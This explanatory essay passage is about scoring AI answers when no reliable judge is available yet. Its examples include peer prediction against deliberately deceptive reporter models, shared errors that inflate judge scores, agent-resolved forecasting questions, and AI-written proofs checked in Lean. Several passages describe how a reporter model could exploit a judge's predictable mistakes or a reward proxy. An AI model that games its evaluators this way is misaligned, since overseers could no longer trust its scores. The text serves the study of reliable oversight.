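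Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores separate honest from deceptive answers. Direct grading did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, but peer prediction still worked when they were more than 100 times the size of the predictor. The researchers explain this with the example of a juror. A capable juror can work out the case without witnesses, so a witness's honesty makes little difference to their guesses, whereas a weak juror has to rely on the witness, so a helpful answer affects their guesses very differently from a misleading one.

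Small predictors were not always better. Across 36 pairings of predictor and reporter, the honest version of a model outscored its deceptive version on 44% to 81% of questions. The highest figure came from a predictor with 7 billion parameters and reporters with 1.5 billion.

Qiu and colleagues also measured how well each kind of score matched the correctness of answers, using reporters with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

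| Parameters of the predictor or judge | Correlation for peer prediction | Correlation for direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All the correlations are low, partly because a continuous score cannot closely match a right-or-wrong label. With the largest predictor, peer prediction tended to give higher scores to wrong answers. The best direct judge did better than the best predictor, so peer prediction looks most useful where no capable judge is available.

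Whether honesty scores higher than deception also depends on how many reporters are deceptive. With four reporters, a predictor with 7 billion parameters scored deception above honesty when two or more were deceptive. A predictor with 360 million parameters still scored honesty higher when two were deceptive, but its results were mixed when three were.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Models may give the same wrong answer without colluding. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models on the larger leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the smaller leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

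Random picking is a low standard, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people fall for the same ones too. Comparing pairs of models with each other is more informative. Two models agreed more often in their mistakes if they came from the same company, had the same design, or were both more accurate. Kim and colleagues estimate that on the smaller leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies share a wrong answer about 60% of the time, rising to about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. On the larger leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy raises the figure from about 40% to 45%.

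Faulty answer keys may explain some of this trend. If the official answer is wrong, two models that both find the right one will appear to have made the same mistake, and better models will find the right one more often. The audits of expert-written benchmarks suggest that such cases are common enough to matter.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. Their measure of similarity resembles the kappa statistic for agreement between doctors' diagnoses, but it adjusts for the models' accuracy and uses the probabilities they give to each option.

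Shared mistakes inflate a judge's scores. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly. Its judge correctly answers 48 of those and 32 of the others, which leaves 18 questions that both get wrong. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of these, the judge will mark about 59 answers as correct instead of 50. Kim and colleagues found this inflation whenever a judge graded models less accurate than itself, especially when the judge and the model came from the same company. Judges underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own answers differed.

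Goel and colleagues had nine judge models grade open-ended answers without an answer key. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). Across the judges, the average correlation between a model's grade and its similarity to the judge was 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects accuracy, since better models resemble good judges more. With accuracy held constant, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65.

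A judge that differs from the model is more useful for training than one that makes the same mistakes. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones, the stronger models improved more on tasks where they had differed more from the weaker ones.

Forecasting models also seem to share mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation was 0.78 after removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data. The paper cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes nearly everyone wrong in the same direction. The comparison with humans is also rough, because the human figures come from different questions.

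There is little reason to assemble a panel of models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77. If the errors are equally large, averaging three such models reduces the error variance only as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters would, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1.3. With a correlation of 0.2, three forecasters are equivalent to 2.1 independent ones.

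Shared mistakes are also easier for a reporter to predict. A model that resembles its future judge can estimate the judge's verdict from its own first impression, even where that impression is wrong. This weakens proposals to wait for a stronger AI judge from the same line of models, although a later judge may no longer make those mistakes. Kim et al. and Goel et al. studied models from early 2025 or before, so their results do not show whether the trend has continued.

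### Rising rewards and missing answers

Chandna and colleagues' two main runs show why these experiments need known answers. The reward rose in both runs, but accuracy improved in only one. Each reward model has its own arbitrary scale, so the reward curves alone could not have shown which run had improved accuracy. Satisfaction in the shop was also an unreliable measure of true utility.

An organiser could train a model on a panel's verdicts about questions like the Othello one and watch the reward increase. But the reward curve would be the only evidence, so the organiser could not check whether the model was learning about self-play or about the panel.

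Some of the known answers in these experiments are people's judgements. Three to five readers without a time limit supplied the correct answers about the stories, and professional fact-checkers decided which political statements were true. Researchers can treat such judgements as the truth when nearly all careful readers would agree, but that agreement is much less likely for a disputed concept.

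The usual remedy is to test the judge on questions with known answers. Kim and colleagues recommend testing each combination of model and judge separately, because the inflation differs from one combination to another. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several predictors on a small set of such questions and keeping the one that works best.

Their own results show that a method that works in one subject could fail in another. Across groups of questions, the correlation between average peer prediction scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. An organiser who tested the method on mathematics would have good reason to trust it there, but might then use it to reward answers about history or ethics, where the scores could be unrelated to accuracy or higher for wrong answers.

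## Later AI systems grading earlier claims

Ozzie Gooen described an early version of deferred evaluation in 2018. He has since proposed having forecasting systems predict how the most trusted AI evaluator ten years from now will rate a strategy someone recommends today, such as a way for a foundation to spend $10 million on preparing for pandemics.

The foundation can use the forecasts long before the rating is made in 2036. If the forecasters expect a rating of 70 for one strategy and 55 for another, it can choose the first today. The later rating gives the forecasters a reason to be careful. The foundation could also pay whoever proposed the strategy according to the forecast.

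Gooen's alternative of waiting for a good enough evaluator avoids relying on a weak judge, but it can distort forecasts, because a trusted evaluator is more likely to appear in some futures than in others. Suppose a strategy for governing AI would deserve a rating of 80 if AI development goes well and 20 if it goes badly, and the two are equally likely. A trusted evaluator has a 90% chance of appearing in the good future and a 30% chance in the bad one, and without an evaluator the forecast is never scored. The strategy deserves an average rating of 50, but a forecaster does best by predicting 65, the average rating when an evaluator appears.

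Unusual strategies are also hard to grade if forecasts discourage people from trying them. Suppose a government has refused for twenty years to sign a treaty, and a new ambassador plans to win over its members of parliament one at a time. Forecasters who rely on the record will expect the plan to get a low rating, and they may be right about most such plans. But if officials follow the forecasts, nobody will try the plan, and the evaluator of 2036 will have to guess what it would have achieved.

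Gooen's more recent work is about using existing language models as judges. In December 2025 he proposed reducing the randomness in their judgements by sampling many judgements, and the Foresight Institute's profile *Ozzie Gooen* lists a 2026 project on using language models to evaluate strategy documents. His organisation, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, announced in June 2026 that it was moving into maintenance mode.

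### Grades for ten-year-old comments

In December 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried something close to Gooen's proposed rating on old material (Karpathy 2025, *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*). He collected the 30 front-page articles from each day of December 2015 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and sent each article and its comments to the language model GPT-5.1. He asked the model for a summary, a short account of what had happened since, awards for the most prescient and most wrong comments, and grades for individual commenters. He then averaged the grades to rank the month's commenters. Processing the 930 discussions took about an hour and cost $58, or about six cents each.

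Each grade depends on one model's reading of a discussion and its own account of the following ten years. According to Karpathy's project page, *HN Time Capsule* (2025), the model could look things up in a browser. The prompt did not define a prediction or specify how much more credit a bold correct guess should get than a cautious one. Few Hacker News comments state a probability, so a proper scoring rule could not have scored most of them. If 80% of new products fail, a commenter who always predicts failure will be right 80% of the time without knowing anything about the products.

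The model could also see who had written each comment, and it may have known which commenters later became well known. The prompt illustrated the format with sample grades for five account names. The model may exaggerate how foreseeable events were, as people do when they know how things turned out.

Karpathy spent a few hours browsing the results and found them very interesting, but he reports no check of the grades' accuracy. He published the code and data, so anyone could remove the names, rerun the prompt with a different model and see how many grades changed. This would be cheap, at six cents a discussion.

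The 2015 commenters did not know that a machine would grade them, so the project does not show how they would have written if they had known. Karpathy expects future models to scrutinise much of what people do today because doing so will cost almost nothing. He takes this as a reason to behave well, but it is also a reason to write comments that a future model will rate highly.

### Settling 1,499 forecasting questions

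Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch measured their judge's mistakes. Their system wrote questions in the autumn of 2025 about events due by the end of December, and AI agents settled them in January 2026. Three copies of an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one with a different prompt, researched each question. When the copies disagreed, as they did on 131 of the 1,499 questions, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 decided the answer.

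An expert forecaster settled a random 100 of the questions by hand, taking 13 minutes on average. At that rate, all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours. The expert found four mistakes by the agents: one wrong "yes", one wrong "no", and two answers to questions they should have declared void because the required data were missing. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. About 71% of the questions resolved to "no", so a judge that always answered "no" would have been wrong far more often.

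The agents struggled with websites that require filling in a form or clicking to load the data, and with finding exact figures in long documents. They also had trouble confirming that something obscure had not happened. One question was whether the United States Treasury would add at least five names connected with Venezuela to its sanctions lists. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they treated the lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened.

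A reporter can foresee this kind of mistake. If it thinks such an addition is 60% likely and expects the agents to overlook half of those that occur, it scores best by reporting 30%. Two wrong answers in a sample of 100 are too few to show how strong the pattern is.

These results come from questions that suited the agents. The system wrote 14,073 questions and kept about a tenth, and another agent had to be very certain that each of these could be settled automatically. The 95% accuracy therefore measures how well agents look up facts published within the last few months. Some of the comments that Karpathy's model graded were probably opinions about what was good or sensible, but nobody had an answer key for those. Neither project shows whether a model could judge if the methods of 2020 would have produced the Othello player.

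### Training a model before the verdict arrives

A model trained in 2026 cannot learn from a verdict due in 2036, and its developers will have replaced it many times by then. Delay also weakens rewards for people, but less severely. At 5% interest, a dollar paid in ten years is worth 61 cents today.

The organiser can avoid the wait by using questions from the past. Turtel and colleagues, who hid later news from their model, also chose events that happened after its original training text ended, so it could not have memorised the answers. Similarly, an organiser could have a model whose knowledge stops in 2016 answer questions from that year, then have a present-day judge score the answers with ten more years of information.

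The forecasts in Turtel and colleagues' experiment, though, were for events days or weeks ahead. A ten-year gap requires a capable model trained on nothing written after 2016, which excludes much of the text that today's models learn from. Telling a current model to ignore what it learned from later text is much easier, but it may not work.

*From Checker to Forecaster* (Manchuliantsau, 2026) describes a small test that illustrates the risk. A language model rated 21 companies from the 2012 to 2014 classes of the start-up programme Y Combinator, six of which later succeeded, using descriptions reconstructed from material of the time. The model ranked a successful company above an unsuccessful one in 68% of possible pairs when the descriptions left out the companies' names, and in 76% when it saw the names. Guessing would give 50%. The increase is what we would expect if the model recognised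 some of the companies, but with so few of them it could easily be chance. Leaving out the names may not prevent recognition, because a distinctive product can also identify a company.

Even a model that knew nothing of events after 2016 would learn from today's judges. If they favour confident prose or share a mistaken view of the last ten years, the model will learn to predict those biases in addition to the truth. It would then apply the same biases to questions that a different judge will settle in 2036. An organiser could check for this by training the model on one judge's verdicts and testing it on those of a very different judge.

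Another way to avoid the wait is to reward the reporter now, using a forecast of the later verdict, but the reporter can then learn the forecast's weaknesses. Manchuliantsau tries to limit this with RouteCast, a system in which language models propose business strategies and extract evidence, but a fixed program calculates the ranking. Persuasive writing cannot change the formula, and the scores are recorded before anyone compares them with the outcomes. On the same 21 companies, RouteCast ranked 76% of the pairs correctly, with a 95% interval from 47% to 98%.

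A fixed formula is also easy to study. In one version, RouteCast split each strategy into stages and used the size of the market and the share a company might win and defend to estimate the value of reaching the last stage. That value dominated the ranking. The ranking was 14 percentage points less accurate than the simpler version's, although this difference could also be chance. A model trained on such a score would probably learn to propose strategies that end in very large markets.

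A system can also learn from a question that is still open. Wei, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents*, built an agent called Milkyway that returns to the same question several times before the outcome is known. Each time, it records its forecast, its evidence and what remains uncertain. A separate step compares these notes to find what the agent should have noticed earlier, such as a source it failed to check. That step then makes at most one small set of changes to a list of instructions for the next attempt. The list may contain advice about what to watch and when to stay uncertain, but no predicted answers. Once the outcome is known, the system can keep, revise or drop the advice.

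Milkyway did well on two forecasting benchmarks, and Wei and colleagues report that the changing instructions helped more than repeated attempts alone. An agent like this could return to a question every year until 2036, but with no outcome to correct it, it may come to treat its later opinions as the truth.

This danger is worse if the organiser rewards forecasters based on later forecasts. Suppose the organiser penalises each forecaster by the squared difference between their own probability this year and next year. An honest, calibrated forecaster will lose points whenever real news arrives, while one who says 50% every year will lose nothing until the judge finally decides. Scoring each forecaster against somebody else's later forecast would stop them from avoiding the penalty this way, but they could still all share a mistake.

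### Judging a small share in full

The organiser may be able to afford a careful verdict on a few answers and only a quick one on the rest. Random checks, besides keeping a reporter honest, can correct the quick judge's scores. Let C be the reporter's loss against the quick verdict, F its loss against the careful verdict, and s the share of answers that the organiser draws at random for careful judging. The reporter's loss is then

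for an answer outside the sample: C

for an answer in the sample: C + (F − C)/s

On average this comes to C + s × (F − C)/s = F, so the reporter has the same incentive as if every answer received the careful verdict.

In the sanctions question, if the Treasury did add the names but the quick agents answer "no", a careful checker would answer "yes". A reporter who said 0.6 loses 0.36 against the agents and would lose 0.16 against the checker. If the organiser draws 5% of the answers for checking, the reporter has a 95% chance of losing 0.36 and a 5% chance of earning a bonus of 3.64, for an average loss of 0.16. The large bonus makes the rewards noisy, but the correction is zero whenever the two judges agree, as they would most of the time if the agents were 95% accurate.

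Sampling saves effort, but if only a judge in 2036 can give the careful verdict, the correction still has to wait until 2036. The method is more useful when a careful judge is already available, such as a panel that can spend a week on each question. The organiser could then keep a separate sample for a judge in 2036 to grade, to find out how wrong the panel had been.

### Choosing a judge that does not exist yet

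The parties to Gooen's agreement have to decide who will identify the most trusted evaluator. If they leave this until 2036, each side will know how the leading candidates answer and will argue for one that supports its position. They could instead fix a rule now, such as taking whichever system scores best on a secret set of questions with known answers. That rule would favour systems that are good at settled questions, which may not be the best at judging strategies.

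Bosse and colleagues found that the choice of model can change a verdict even on a simple factual question. They asked whether the United States Department of Transportation would list any road-safety grants from a certain programme on its website during the last weeks of 2025. Gemini 3 Pro found that the current page had been updated within the period and answered from that. Opus 4.5, depending on its prompt, either concluded that it could not verify the answer or found archived copies of the page from that time.

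Two copies of the Gemini agent with the same prompt also gave different answers to 70 of the 1,499 questions, and changing the prompt raised this to about 100. Sampling many answers, as Gooen proposes, would average out the random differences but not a preference that appears in every sample.

Standards may change between the forecast and the rating. Suppose a foundation funds cheaper chicken farming, and the evaluators of 2036 give more weight to animal suffering than those of 2026. They will rate the project lower than the 2026 evaluators would have, even if everything goes as planned. A forecaster has to predict this change in standards, whether people consider it moral progress or a fashion.

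An organiser could measure part of the change by keeping a copy of a 2026 evaluator and showing it the evidence from 2036. If the old system rates the strategy 70 and the new one rates it 50 on the same evidence, the 20-point difference comes from how they reason or what they value, not from new facts. A model that anyone can download is easy to keep, but a company may withdraw a commercial one long before 2036.

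A later AI system will also have learned from what people wrote about the claims it judges. The Hacker News comments had been public for ten years, so GPT-5.1 may have been trained on them, along with what people later wrote about the same companies. This is mostly an advantage, since the judge is supposed to be better informed. But people write more about a popular falsehood than about a dull correction, so the judge may have learned the falsehood instead.

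The problem is greater if the reporter is a widely used AI system. Such a system might give the same mistaken account of a policy to millions of people, some of whom would repeat it in articles and reports. An evaluator trained on that material could treat the mistake as common knowledge. Hiding the original answer from the evaluator would not help, because the evaluator would already have absorbed its content in training. The organiser could give the evaluator a fixed set of primary documents and require it to cite them, but the beliefs it acquired in training would still affect how it read them.

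The evaluator may even have been trained on the reporter's output, because developers often train new models partly on the output of older ones. Models from the same company also share more mistakes than models from different companies do. Choosing an evaluator from a competitor would reduce this overlap and prevent a company from rating its own model, which matters if the rating affects the company's reputation.

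### Mathematical proofs and two kinds of judge

OpenAI's release of AI-written mathematics on 6 October 2026 shows how a mechanical check compares with waiting for experts. The release contained 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, describing progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised another 14, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

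About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave that share at the end of November and counted three withdrawals. Whether Lean accepts a proof does not depend on anyone's opinion, so the organiser can score these results by that outcome, without a later judge. A model rewarded for proofs that pass the check gains nothing by writing persuasively.

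Somebody still has to confirm that the Lean version states what the mathematicians meant. The trouble with this step became clear after OpenAI announced a solution in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize. OpenAI published a written proof that solutions can break down, and a Lean version of it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* notes that, by 20 September, no outside group appeared to have announced that it had checked whether the formal statements matched those the prize requires.

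A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then compared the two versions. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) shows that, at one step, the Lean code proves a weaker statement than the paper does, because it assumes stricter limits on how fast certain functions change. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. The computer's check therefore supports the theorem but doesn't show that the written argument is sound.

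Checking a proof in Lean also does not show whether the result is new or important. OpenAI had formalised the proofs in an earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. According to Scientific American, experts who read that release found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

Mathematicians still have to check the results that lack a Lean proof, which usually takes months or even years for a major result, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones, Infobae reports. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted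 some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him.

A panel's deadline could create a predictable error, because an unread proof can still be right. Suppose a reporter is 95% sure that a proof is correct but sees only a 40% chance that any expert will finish reading it within two years. If the panel counts unread proofs as "not accepted", the reporter can expect the best score by reporting 38%. The organiser could leave unread proofs unscored, but experts would choose what to read, and most verdicts would go to famous problems and clearly written papers. Paying referees to read a random sample would avoid this.

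OpenAI relied more on outside experts for its next results, announced on 26 October. One is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists, two of whom helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, will lead the checking, and that OpenAI published the proof and its Lean version at their request. Another is a claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times reported that a committee of five physicists was withholding the 1,147-page proof until convinced it was correct, so nobody outside the committee could check it in the meantime.

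AI systems can judge such work too. In an article republished by Superinteressante as *“Matematicalipse”?*, a mathematician at Monash University describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about the October manuscripts. It labeled at least one of the prominent results a serious hallucination. One OpenAI model can therefore reject another's results, but this verdict also needs checking because a model may reject a correct proof that it cannot follow.

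The manuscripts offer an easy way to test AI judges. OpenAI plans to add more Lean proofs, so researchers could have several AI systems grade the remaining 58% of the main results now, store the grades, and compare them with the formal checks as they arrive. A proof that nobody formalises may still be correct, so the comparison would reveal more about the judges' wrong rejections than about their wrong acceptances. To measure wrong acceptances, researchers could include manuscripts with known errors, such as the three that OpenAI withdrew, provided the judges had not already read about the withdrawal.
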